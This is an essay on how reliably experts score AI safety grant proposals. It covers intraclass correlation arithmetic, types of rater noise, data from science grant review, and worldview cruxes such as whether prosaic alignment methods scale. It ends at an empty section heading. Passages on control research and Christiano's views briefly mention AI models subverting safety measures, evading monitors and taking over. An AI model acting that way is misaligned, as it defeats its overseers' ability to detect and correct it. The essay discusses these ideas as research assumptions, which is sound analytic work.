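# Worldview disagreement and rater noise in expert assessments of AI safety work

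## Who rates AI safety work and how agreement is measured

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, including human extinction. Grants fund much of this work, at least outside AI companies, and funders usually ask experts to score the proposals. The experts often disagree. Part of the disagreement may be rater noise, meaning variation in scores that reflects neither the proposal nor any belief the expert would defend on reflection, such as variation from a rushed reading or a personal idea of what a 4 means. Part of it may come from the experts' worldviews, meaning their linked beliefs about how AI will develop and what would make it safe. An expert who thinks today's training methods will carry over to much stronger systems has good reason to like proposals that another equally careful expert considers a waste of money.

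Funders rely on these scores because they cannot observe the outcome they are paying for. A charity that hands out mosquito nets can count the nets and, eventually, deaths from malaria. An AI safety funder wants to lower the probability of a catastrophe that has not happened. If it never happens, nobody will be able to tell which grants helped, and papers, citations and new hires mainly show that the grantee was active. Science funders have a milder form of this problem. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, point out that grant review has no gold standard for a good outcome, and that researchers have instead used agreement among reviewers as one check on the process. EA Funds, a grantmaker that launched a new AI fund in 2026, expects most of its early-stage grants to return little or nothing and an occasional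 big success to make up for the rest. With payoffs this skewed, even a funder with a decent measure of outcomes would have few informative cases to learn from.

### The raters

A rater here is any expert who scores work for a funder or a survey. At the Long-Term Future Fund, which made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million from 2017 on, the raters were the fund's own managers. One manager assessed each application and scored it from −5 to +5, colleagues could add their scores, and the fund made the grant if the average met a threshold. The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* puts that threshold at 2.0 to 2.5 historically and 2.9 at the time of writing. The ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes the same scale with a threshold of 2.5 to 3. Most of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers worked part-time, by design. *Closing the LTFF, Spending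 Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), which announced the fund's end, argues that full-time grantmakers spend too little time near the work to form deep views of it. The successor at EA Funds has nevertheless hired a full-time team. Neither fund has data on whether part-time or full-time grantmakers give better ratings.

Other funders invite outsiders to evaluate applicants. Twelve "recommenders" advised the donor Jaan Tallinn in 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in resulting recommendations. Instead of giving each applicant a score, as a fund manager would, recommenders enter a curve showing the value of each additional dollar. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund requires them to skim every eligible application but not to evaluate each one fully, which could add some noise to their ratings. On a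 newer platform, named evaluators rank projects by priority and funders choose which evaluators to follow. In *Lightcone Commons*, the platform's founder, Oliver Habryka (2026), expects funders to give out $15–25 million in the first round. He advises funders who don't already trust an evaluator to set aside about ten hours, partly to read the evaluators' other writing and understand their worldviews.

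Government funders select AI safety projects much as science funders do. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how the institute cut more than 800 applications to 101 on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, then sent full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board before funding 60. At the other extreme, Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 22 people who have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million from their own budgets, so the grant itself is the rating. Survey respondents rate research without awarding grants. The *Expert Survey* of AI safety and security research priorities asked 53 experts how important and how tractable they found 105 areas of technical research.

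Some people evaluate grants for more than one funder, so when two funders favour the same grantee, both decisions may reflect one person's opinion. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz both served as recommenders for Tallinn in 2025 and signed up as evaluators for Lightcone Commons. Mowshowitz says in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that he has done four rounds with the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Caleb Parikh led the Long-Term Future Fund, directs the ARM Fund and evaluates for Lightcone Commons.

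### The kinds of agenda

These people ultimately score an agenda, whether the form names a grant, an organisation or a research area. An agenda is a line of research or policy work that one or more organisations pursue to reduce risk from advanced AI.

Much of the technical work deals with existing models. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on "iterative alignment" alone, which means nudging a model towards good behaviour by optimising its outputs. Other researchers working on current models try to read a model's internal workings (interpretability), erase dangerous knowledge from it (unlearning), or get useful work out of a model that may be trying to sabotage its overseers (control). Nearly all of this work uses prosaic methods, meaning alignment methods that build on present machine learning and need no new theory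 of intelligence.

People who prefer prosaic methods can still disagree about a great deal. According to Arb Research, iterative alignment works only if progress is fairly smooth, the relevant capabilities are harder to get than alignment, training does not produce a model with an internal optimiser and goals of its own, and deception is hard for a model that has not practised it. Control research assumes nearly the opposite, that the model is already misaligned and actively subverting the safety measures.

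Theoretical researchers try to define goals, agents or trustworthy reasoning mathematically, so that the case for safety would not depend on how current models happen to behave. Many of them doubt that prosaic methods will hold for systems much smarter than people. The line between theoretical and prosaic work is blurry, though. For example, UK AISI funds a project by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford on a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which is theoretical work aimed at present-day neural networks.

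Evaluations measure what a model can do or tends to do, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or deceiving its users. They make a model safer only if someone acts on the results, so a rater's score for evaluation work includes a guess about whether companies and governments will act. Governance agendas address what companies and governments do more directly, through laws, company rules, standards and international agreements. Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, issued a separate *Request for proposals* on AI governance that covers research, training programmes and general support for organisations.

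Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research has two aims, which are to find safety techniques for agents near human level and to find techniques that could scale to superintelligence. A proposal can do a lot for one aim and nothing for the other. A rater who must give it a single score has to decide which future to have in mind, and two raters may decide differently without either noticing.

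### Inter-rater reliability and the ICC

Inter-rater reliability is how far different raters' scores of the same items agree. The usual statistic for it is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the items rated. In the one-way model, which Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, apply to science grants, each score is a sum:

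score = μ + δ + e

Here μ is the average over everything, δ is how far this particular proposal sits above or below that average, and e is whatever is left over. If δ has variance τ² and e has variance σ², then

ICC = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

An ICC of 1 means that raters always give a proposal the same score, and scores differ only between proposals. At 0, knowing which proposal a score belongs to doesn't help predict the score. The ICC is also the expected correlation between two raters' scores of the same proposals.

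A made-up example, on the −5 to +5 scale:

| Proposal | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Theory | −2 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Governance | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The overall mean is 2. The three proposal means lie 1, −2 and 1 away from it. Square those distances and add them to get 6, multiply by the three raters to get 18, and divide by 2 (one less than the number of proposals). The result, 9, is the mean square between proposals, or MSB. Next, take each score's distance from its own row's mean. The squares add up to 14 for interpretability, 14 for theory and 2 for governance, 30 in all. Dividing by 6 (two for each row) gives 5, the mean square within proposals, or MSW. With k raters per proposal, the estimate is

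ICC = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1) × MSW) = (9 − 5) / (9 + 2 × 5) ≈ 0.21

So only about a fifth of the variance comes from differences between the proposals. A rule of thumb from psychological assessment counts an ICC under 0.4 as poor, though Erosheva and colleagues, who repeat the rule, advise using it with discretion. Three real proposals would be too few to estimate an ICC because the margin of error would be too large, but the arithmetic is the same for three hundred. A funder who decides on the average of all three scores should consider the reliability of that average, which is τ² / (τ² + σ²/k). Here that works out as (MSB − MSW) / MSB, or 4/9, about 0.44.

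The ICC depends on the proposals as much as on the raters. Without the theory row, the two remaining proposals both average 3. With no variance between proposals, the formula gives −0.5, which standard fitting methods report as zero, even though the raters are no worse than before. A similar drop occurs in real grant review when analysts look only at the best proposals. A fund that screens out weak AI safety applications before scoring should therefore expect a low ICC among the rest, almost regardless of its raters.

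In the one-way model, the error term e contains all the variation in ratings that the other terms don't capture. A rater adds to it by marking everyone a point too low, by misreading the budget, or by concluding after ten years of thought that interpretability can't work on superhuman systems.

### Agreement, accuracy and usefulness

An intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) measures how closely raters agree with each other. It doesn't measure how close their scores come to the amount by which the work would reduce risk, or whether a funder would spend money better with the ratings than without them.

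Raters can agree and still be wrong. If everyone on a panel accepts the assumptions behind iterative alignment, their scores might match almost perfectly, but if those assumptions are false, the whole panel will overrate the same proposals. Raters can also agree because they have seen each other's answers. A commenter on *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (2026), which announced a small open grant round with three reviewers, warned that reviewers might anchor on early comments or recognisable names. The organisers replied that they had considered hiding the reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for that round. Such anchoring would raise the ICC without adding any information.

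Low agreement implies some inaccuracy, since raters who contradict each other cannot all be right. In standard measurement theory, the correlation between a score and the truth cannot exceed the square root of the reliability, which is about 0.46 for an ICC of 0.21. But this limit applies to a rater picked at random from the pool. If rater 3 has the correct worldview, rater 3's scores could be excellent, and the low ICC would reflect errors by the other two.

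Even accurate ratings may not be of much use. A panel that correctly identifies the hopeless applications but cannot distinguish among the good ones does not help the funder with the hard choices. If payoffs are as skewed as EA Funds expects, a panel could be right about nearly every proposal and still miss the one that would have produced most of the value.

### One number, two causes

In the table above, raters 1 and 2 put the proposals in the same order: interpretability, governance, theory. Rater 3 puts interpretability last. That is the pattern to expect if the first two trust prosaic methods and the third doesn't. Now shuffle the scores within each row:

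| Proposal | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Theory | 3 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Governance | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

No two raters now rank the proposals in the same order, and the scores could have come from three people rating in a hurry. With so few proposals, this pattern or the earlier one could be due to chance. The ICC is still 0.21 because each row contains the same numbers as before, and the one-way formula ignores which rater gave which score.

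A funder should respond differently to careless scores than to careful scores that reflect different beliefs. If the scores are careless, the funder can give raters more time, clarify the scale, or add raters. Independent errors tend to cancel when scores are averaged, so using nine raters instead of three would raise the reliability of the average from 0.44 to about 0.71. If the scores are careful but the raters' beliefs differ, asking for more care won't help, and adding raters from the same pool will only give a more precise estimate of the pool's average opinion. That average depends on how many people of each persuasion the funder happened to invite. The funder has to find out what the raters believe and then decide how to handle the differences.

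The philosopher Carole Lee (2012), in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*, raised the same problem for science at large. Psychometric researchers had treated low reliability as damning for peer review. Lee answered that reviewers can properly disagree about how to interpret and apply the criteria, and that until someone works out how much of the variance comes from this, low reliability could reflect either reasonable disagreement or arbitrary differences. Hill, in *Peer review agreement*, takes her argument as a reason not to reduce reviews to numbers before reviewers have had a chance to discuss their differences. He also quotes her concession that when reliability is low, the outcome can depend on whose perspective the process happens to include. In the first table, the theory proposal would clear a bar of 2.9 if rater 3 alone scored it and fail if either of the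 others did, however carefully all three had read it.

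## Random error among expert reviewers of science grants

Science funders have measured disagreement among their reviewers for decades. The reviewers usually work in or near the proposal's field and score it against published criteria, so the figures give some idea of how much experts disagree even when the field's purpose is not in dispute.

### Three kinds of noise

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divided this kind of error into level noise, stable pattern noise and occasion noise. Level noise is a difference in overall leniency, as when one judge generally gives longer sentences for bank robbery than another. Stable pattern noise is a rater's consistent reaction to a particular type of case. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one reviewer who is always harsher than colleagues on quantitative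 proposals and another who is harsher on qualitative ones. Occasion noise occurs when the same person judges the same thing differently on another day, as when a radiologist reads one mammogram two ways, an example from *How noisy is your company* in strategy+business.

In the one-way model behind the ICC, all of this sits inside the error term e. Written out, the model becomes

score = μ + δ + level + pattern + occasion

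Suppose that the average of all possible raters would put a proposal at 3 on the −5 to +5 scale. One rater marks everything a point too low, takes off another 1.5 because the proposal is purely theoretical, and loses 0.5 of enthusiasm by reading it at the end of a long day. That rater's score is 0. If the parts are independent of each other, their variances add up to the error variance:

σ² = σ²(level) + σ²(pattern) + σ²(occasion)

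A funder can remove most level noise by subtracting each rater's average from their scores, provided the rater has scored enough proposals of a similar mix. Averaging scores that the same rater gives a proposal at two different times would reduce occasion noise. Neither method reduces pattern noise, which is also the kind most easily confused with a worldview. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that noise means unwanted variability, and that "unwanted" is an important part of the definition. If two doctors give a patient different diagnoses, at least one of them is wrong. But a reviewer who marks down theory may dislike reading it, or may have good reasons to think it won't work. Only the dislike counts as rater noise, but the scores look the same in both cases.

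Occasion noise is easier to interpret, since few people change their view of a whole field in two weeks. Schmaling and Gallo (2024), in *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, measured it directly after finding no earlier measurement for grant reviewers. They asked 605 experienced reviewers to score short summaries of invented proposals, and 83 of them scored the same summaries again two weeks later. Each of the 83 saw one summary of an outstanding proposal and another that described a risky approach, a risky investigator or both.

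Because everyone scored the same text, the ICC between the two rounds is the share of the variance between reviewers that persisted two weeks later. For the overall score of the outstanding proposal it was 0.61, so about 40% of the variance was occasion noise. Averaged over all six scores, the ICC ranged from 0.31 to 0.52 depending on the summary, which would make occasion noise about half to 70% of the variance. But the groups for the riskier proposals had only 26 to 30 people, and their ICCs for the overall score ranged from 0.00 to 0.62. The second form also left out the numbers and used only words such as "excellent", which may have added some inconsistency, while reviewers who remembered their earlier answers would have looked more consistent than they were.

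### Two experiments with NIH proposals

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, usually has about three reviewers score a proposal from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor) before a panel discusses it. Elizabeth Pier, Molly Carnes and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison could not study the records of real reviews, so they ran an experiment, published in 2018, in which 43 reviewers in four mock panels reviewed 25 real proposals for R01 grants, which fund a single investigator's or team's project. Most reviewers wrote critiques and gave preliminary scores for two proposals each. The 83 scores gave an ICC of exactly zero, and Erosheva and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval with an upper limit of 0.14.

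Pier's team also compared the number of strengths and weaknesses in each written critique with the scores. Each reviewer gave worse scores when they listed more weaknesses. But Pier says in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that there was "really no consistency" in how different people turned the number of weaknesses into a score. Two reviewers could find the same number of faults, and one would treat them as small repairs while the other treated them as grounds for rejection. Some of this is ordinary leniency, which a funder could correct for. But leniency can't fully explain the zero agreement between reviewers' scores, because reviewers didn't agree about a proposal's quality in their written critiques either.

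NIH panels discuss proposals before they settle on final scores, but in the mock panels, discussion increased agreement only within each panel. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Alpha among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion it was 0.67 within panels, but −0.05, slightly worse than chance, between panels that had discussed the same proposals. Pier (2017) describes how panellists establish common ground about the criteria as well as the proposal, and each panel seems to have established its own. A funder who sees a panel converge after discussion therefore can't conclude that a second panel would have reached the same decision.

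The mock panels produced only about three scores per proposal. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01*, had about 26. They reused data from an experiment on race and gender bias in which 412 scientists each reviewed three out of 48 R01 proposals, for $300 and with a month to do it. The experimenters had matched reviewers to proposals by expertise and replaced the applicants' names with invented ones. NIH had funded half of the proposals at the first attempt. It had turned down the other half and funded them later after revision, and the reviewers saw the original, unsuccessful versions. (The psychologist Markus Brauer worked on both this experiment and Pier's, so the two don't come from entirely separate groups.)

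With three reviewers, the average score for Overall Impact, which matters most in funding decisions, had a reliability of 0.2. Forscher and colleagues estimate that it would take 12 reviewers to reach 0.5, the lowest reliability they consider reasonable for choosing grants. Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, possibly because they could count earlier grants and publications, which is a reliable method whether or not it picks the best science. They agreed much less about the project's significance. Reaching 0.5 on that criterion would take 17 reviewers if differences in leniency are ignored and 21 if they count as error.

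Those two numbers give a rough breakdown of the variance. Reliability reaches 0.5 when the error variance, divided by the number of reviewers, equals the variance between proposals. So for each unit of variance between proposals, there must be about 17 units of error from sources other than leniency and about 4 from leniency. Of these 22 units, proposals account for about 5%, leniency for a little under 20%, and pattern noise, occasion noise and any reasoned disagreement between reviewers for the remaining three quarters or so. The experiment can't separate these last three, because nobody scored the same proposal twice.

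The reviewers did not discuss their scores with each other because the conference call they expected never took place. Forscher and colleagues accept that discussion might have made the final scores more reliable. The results from Pier's panels suggest that it would have improved agreement within each group, but perhaps nothing else.

### What averaging can do

If a single rater's ICC is r, the reliability of the average of k raters is

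R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which is τ² / (τ² + σ²/k) rewritten in terms of r. With a single-rater ICC of 0.1, three raters give

R = 3 × 0.1 / (1 + 2 × 0.1) = 0.3 / 1.2 = 0.25

and twelve raters give

R = 12 × 0.1 / (1 + 11 × 0.1) = 1.2 / 2.1 ≈ 0.57

The first few raters help a lot, and after that the gains get expensive. Turning the formula round gives the number of raters needed for a target reliability:

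k = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

A funder with r = 0.1 would need 0.75 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.25) = 27 raters per proposal to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. At r = 0.3, it would need seven. Applying the formula in reverse to the experiment with 412 scientists gives an ICC of about 0.08 for a single reviewer.

Most estimates from real grant review are higher than that. Hesselberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders for one of the largest and newest studies of the question. They published their analysis plan before running the statistics. The ICC for a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. Applications typically had three to five reviewers, and averaging their scores raised the ICC to between 0.50 and 0.65. Reaching 0.75 would take 8 to 14 reviewers. Erosheva and colleagues list an Austrian estimate in the same range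 and add two of their own, one from a random sample of NIH applications and one from the American Institute of Biological Sciences, which runs reviews for other funders. The last column of the table below applies the Spearman-Brown formula to each single-reviewer figure.

| Proposals | Single-reviewer ICC | Average of three reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| NIH mock panels, 25 funded proposals | 0.00 | 0.00 |
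| NIH experiment, 48 eventually funded proposals | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Foundation Dam, Norway, 1,716 applications | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Research Council of Norway, 21,627 applications | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Kavli Trust, Norway, 297 applications | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Austrian Science Fund, 8,329 applications | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Norwegian Cancer Society, 1,050 applications | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| NIH, random sample of 2,076 applications | 0.34 | 0.61 |
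| American Institute of Biological Sciences, 72 applications | 0.37 | 0.64 |

Journal reviewers agree with each other about as much as the more consistent grant reviewers do. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found a mean intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.34.

*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework* seems to contradict these findings. It reports that the experts who reviewed applications for the EU's Marie Curie research grants agreed very closely, even before they met to discuss them. But reviewers can give similar scores and still have a low ICC. Hesselberg and colleagues also measured disagreement as the distance in points between a reviewer's score and the application's average. Foundation Dam, the funder with the smallest distances,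 also had the lowest ICC. Its scores were bunched together, so there was little difference between applications for the reviewers to agree about. Something similar may be true of the Marie Curie grants, where most applications were strong.

When Hesselberg and colleagues removed each reviewer's leniency or strictness from the Norwegian scores, average disagreement fell by only about 1.5%, which suggests that this kind of noise is small. They conclude that calibrating or replacing individual reviewers would not achieve much. Their other evidence for this, that stable reviewer tendencies account for 3.1% of the variance, is weaker. This is variance in how far scores lie from the average, so it shows that few reviewers are habitual outliers. Reviewers with strong and opposite tastes could produce the same result if most of them were about equally far from the average. Hesselberg and colleagues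 acknowledge that their measure can't separate justified from unjustified disagreement.

Funders might prefer to reduce the noise in individual scores instead of paying for a dozen reviewers. Hesselberg and colleagues suggest clearer criteria and more structured forms, but with modest expectations. They cite a Cochrane review that found only ten controlled trials of reviewer training and no clear evidence that any method worked. Boudreau (2026) reviewed randomised experiments inside working peer review systems and also found little causal research on the subject. Averaging more scores is the only remedy with a predictable effect, and that effect depends on the reviewers' errors being independent.

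### Restriction of range

Some critics have taken the mock panels' ICC of zero as a sign that peer review is completely arbitrary. Erosheva and colleagues object that NIH had funded all 25 proposals, which put them in roughly the top 18%. Leaving out the weaker proposals, known as restriction of range, lowers the ICC however good the reviewers are, just as removing the theory row did in the made-up table of scores.

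To measure the effect, they ranked the proposals in each of the two data sets at the bottom of the table by average score, then recalculated the ICC for only the top-ranked proposals. The single-reviewer ICC for the full range was 0.34 for NIH and 0.37 for the American Institute of Biological Sciences. It was practically zero in both when they included less than about the top 70% of proposals. They also show that with two or three reviewers per proposal, chance can easily produce an estimate of exactly zero when the true value is slightly higher.

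The objection is right about the zero, but the demonstration probably exaggerates the effect. Erosheva and colleagues picked the top proposals using the same scores whose agreement they then measured, which directly narrows the spread of the averages. In Pier's experiment, the selection came from NIH's earlier decisions, made by other reviewers. By a rough calculation, if those decisions were about as reliable as a three-reviewer average (0.61) and quality follows a bell curve, taking the top 18% would remove about half of the true variance between proposals and lower the single-reviewer ICC from 0.34 to about 0.21. That is noticeably above Pier's confidence interval, although the interval may be unreliable with only 25 proposals.

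Restriction of range is also a weaker explanation for the experiment with 412 scientists, because its proposals had originally received NIH scores from 1.4 to 5.7, and NIH's panels had thought four of them too weak to discuss. The set still lacked proposals that never got funded, which would have been the easiest to agree about. The reviewers also had no real money to award and didn't know who the applicants were. Knowing an applicant's reputation might well make real reviewers agree more without making them better at judging the science. The true figure for a single NIH reviewer facing the full range of applications is probably closer to 0.34 than to 0.08.

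The restricted figure can still be the relevant one for a funder, because once the hopeless applications are gone, the remaining decisions are all about proposals in the upper part of the range. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a proposal was good enough to fund for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones. Part of the gap arises because the cutoff was close to the top of the scale, so two reviewers could give a poor proposal quite different scores and still both reject it. Erosheva and colleagues add that NIH asks reviewers to rate each proposal relative to all possible applications. Reviewers might draw finer distinctions among the best ones if asked to compare only those.

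### Reviewers with different expertise

Another objection is that funders choose reviewers for their different expertise. If a statistician finds a fatal flaw in the sample size and a biologist finds the hypothesis exciting, their scores will differ and both may be right. Hill goes further, arguing that there is little point in inviting several reviewers if they ought to agree. That doesn't follow, because a funder might want several opinions since each one contains error, just as a surveyor measures the same distance more than once. But he is right that agreement isn't the only thing a funder should want from reviewers.

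The Norwegian data give some support for this. Hesselberg and colleagues predicted that hand-picked specialists would agree more than general panel members, but the specialists' disagreement was higher by about 15% of the average. They suggest that specialists notice more of the issues on which informed people differ, though specialists may also have received the most complicated applications. Reviewers with an in-depth role disagreed slightly less, by about 6%. Disagreement therefore seems to fall slightly with extra effort but not with extra knowledge.

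Differing expertise doesn't explain why a reviewer would score the same summary differently two weeks later, or why two reviewers who list equally many weaknesses would give different scores. Even when disagreement is useful, the outcome still depends on which three reviewers a proposal happens to get. Hesselberg and colleagues compare this to a thermometer whose readings moments apart differ by 3 °C. Nobody could rely on such a thermometer, however good the reason for the variation.

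### What carries over to AI safety

Leniency, tiredness and private ideas of what a score means are not specific to biomedicine, and there is no obvious reason why AI safety raters would be free of them. If a single safety rater were about as reliable as a single Norwegian reviewer, reliability would be 0.2 to 0.3 at a fund that relied mainly on one manager's score, and 0.4 to 0.55 for a panel of three. Many decisions near the funding threshold would then change with a different choice of raters, even if all the raters shared one worldview. A low ICC among AI safety raters is poor evidence that their worldviews differ, because science reviewers produce low ICCs too.

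The figures for science reviewers also include disagreement between schools of thought, so subtracting them from the disagreement among safety raters would not isolate the effect of worldview. Nobody has worked out how much schools of thought contribute to the science figures. If they contributed a lot, reviewers would probably disagree more in fields with fewer shared standards. In Norway, disagreement was highest in the humanities and lowest in mathematics and the natural sciences, but the gap was only about 13% of the average. The Austrian Science Fund's data, by contrast, showed higher reliability in the humanities than in the biosciences.

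Members of science panels mostly agree on what counts as progress. One of the NIH panels whose proposals went into the 412-scientist experiment covers tumour progression and metastasis. Its members may argue over whether an experiment will work, but they will rarely doubt that understanding metastasis better is good. AI safety raters can disagree about whether a project's success would be good. Someone who expects present alignment methods to fail on much more capable systems may think that a project which improves them will achieve nothing even if it succeeds, or that it will do harm by making companies overconfident. Significance is most of what the rater of an AI safety grant has to judge, and in the NIH experiment it took 21 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5 on significance, even though they were judging work in their own field.

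The Spearman-Brown formula is also less trustworthy here because it assumes that raters' errors are uncorrelated. If two raters are both wrong about whether prosaic methods will scale, they will misjudge the same proposals in the same direction, and averaging their scores will not remove the error.

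## Worldview disagreement and the questions it turns on

Two raters can read a proposal carefully and agree about what it would achieve in any given future, yet score it very differently because they expect different futures.

### Credence times value

To score an agenda, a rater can ask how much it would be worth in each way the future might go, then weight each answer by how likely that future seems. The weight is the rater's credence, meaning the probability they assign to that future:

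score = (credence in world 1 × value in world 1) + (credence in world 2 × value in world 2) + …

Take just two worlds. In one, prosaic methods scale, meaning that they keep working on AI systems far more capable than people. In the other, they don't. Suppose a prosaic agenda is worth 10 if prosaic methods scale and 1 if not, while a theoretical agenda is worth 1 if they scale and 8 if not. A rater with a credence of 0.8 in scaling gets

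prosaic: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2

theoretical: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4

and a rater with a credence of 0.2 gets

prosaic: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8

theoretical: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.6

These two raters agree on how valuable each agenda would be in each world, but they rank the agendas in opposite order. Although neither rater was careless, the one-way formula gives their four scores an ICC of −0.84, which is effectively zero, as in the NIH mock panels.

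If p is a rater's credence in scaling, the prosaic agenda scores 1 + 9p and the theoretical one 8 − 7p. The scores are equal when p is 7/16, or about 0.44. Whether two raters rank the agendas the same way is therefore a poor guide to how far apart their beliefs are. Raters at 0.43 and 0.45 would rank them in opposite orders, even though their scores for each agenda would differ by less than 0.2. Raters at 0.5 and 0.95 would agree on the ranking, but their scores for the prosaic agenda would differ by about four points.

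A question is a crux if a different answer to it would change a rater's score. Scaling is a crux for both of these agendas because their values depend so much on the answer. An agenda worth 5 in both worlds would get a 5 from every rater, whatever they thought about scaling. Real raters also disagree about how much an agenda is worth in each world, and their scores would also contain the level, pattern and occasion noise found among science reviewers.

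Few raters write this calculation down, but Paul Christiano, who wrote an essay called "Prosaic AI alignment" in 2016, has come close. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he explains why he has gone back to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical explanations of why neural networks behave as they do. He gives a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, which corresponds to a credence of about 0.75 that they scale. With the made-up values above, a credence of 0.75 gives 7.75 for the prosaic agenda and 2.75 for the theoretical one, so by this calculation he should be working on prosaic methods.

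He chose theory because he was judging what one more project would add. He thinks most alignment researchers should be building scientific understanding, with a little effort going to fundamentally new methods. He also thinks the safety community undervalues those new methods. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals, and he expects its next few years of work to reduce risk by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. So two raters with identical beliefs could give opposite rankings if one scored each agenda as a whole and the other scored the next grant to it.

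### The main cruxes

People disagree widely about how hard alignment is. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* uses a scale from Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, which runs from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP (an open problem in computer science) to impossible. It estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years of work over about 200 years, and that Apollo was a couple of orders of magnitude bigger. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy belongs at the impossible end, since he compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) contrasts Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe with the view of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, that the chance is effectively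 zero.

A probability of catastrophe does not measure difficulty, though. Christiano's estimate for AI takeover is close to his 20–30% for existing methods breaking down, but he calls this partly a coincidence. Developers might apply working methods badly, or the methods might fail and someone might find a replacement in time.

A narrower question is whether prosaic methods scale. Christiano worries that they could all fail together. Much current research aims to understand and shape how models generalise from their training, and none of it will work if very capable models end up pursuing whatever training rewards, however developers arrange the details. Other researchers try to monitor models or stop them from doing harm, which fails once people can't recognise a harmful action even when someone points it out. Better detection would reveal the problem without necessarily fixing it. Christiano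 still thinks existing methods will probably work in principle. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction.

Some of this disagreement may be about words. A commenter on Christiano's post objected that existing methods have already failed to align existing models, so it made no sense to talk about them scaling. Christiano replied that by "break down" he meant that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. The commenter said this cleared up most of the confusion, but still doubted that there were many real alignment techniques to scale, as opposed to ordinary reinforcement learning. If a funder had asked them both before that exchange how likely existing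 methods were to scale, they would have been answering different questions.

The timing of powerful AI matters because research takes time. Christiano wants ARC to succeed before superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete, and an agenda that needs ten years is worth little if powerful AI is two years away. Safety experts have long disagreed about how powerful AI will be built as well as when. *Big Picture AI Safety* is based on interviews with 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven roughly expected the first human-level AI to be a scaled-up language model with some tweaks, and four expected something quite different. Four thought that progress would become extremely fast once AI could do AI research, while one thought this unlikely.

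Policy could provide more time if governments or companies can slow development. Christiano thinks delaying uncontrollable AI by four years would be very hard even after dramatic evidence of danger, and is less likely than not to happen. He expects a delay of months or years, and sees that as a reason to start on new methods now. Others are more hopeful about policy, and companies have lately moved a little toward slowing down. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of AI news, lists reports from late November that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model and that OpenAI had joined it in calling for a slower pace, without giving specifics. A voluntary delay by one company is some evidence that slowing down is possible, but weak evidence that a four-year delay is.

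The answers to these questions also interact. Suppose a governance agenda that aims to delay powerful AI has these values:

| | Policy can delay AI | Policy can't delay AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prosaic methods scale | 4 | 1 |
| Prosaic methods don't scale | 9 | 1 |

Delay is worth most when nobody yet has a method that works. If two raters both give delay an even chance, independently of scaling, the one with a credence of 0.8 in scaling scores the agenda 3.0 and the one with 0.2 scores it 4.5. Their governance scores differ even though they agree about policy. If the rater with the lower credence instead gives delay only a one in ten chance, that rater's score drops to 1.7, below the other rater's 3.0. So people who are equally pessimistic about alignment can give governance very different scores.

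### The difficulty an agenda assumes

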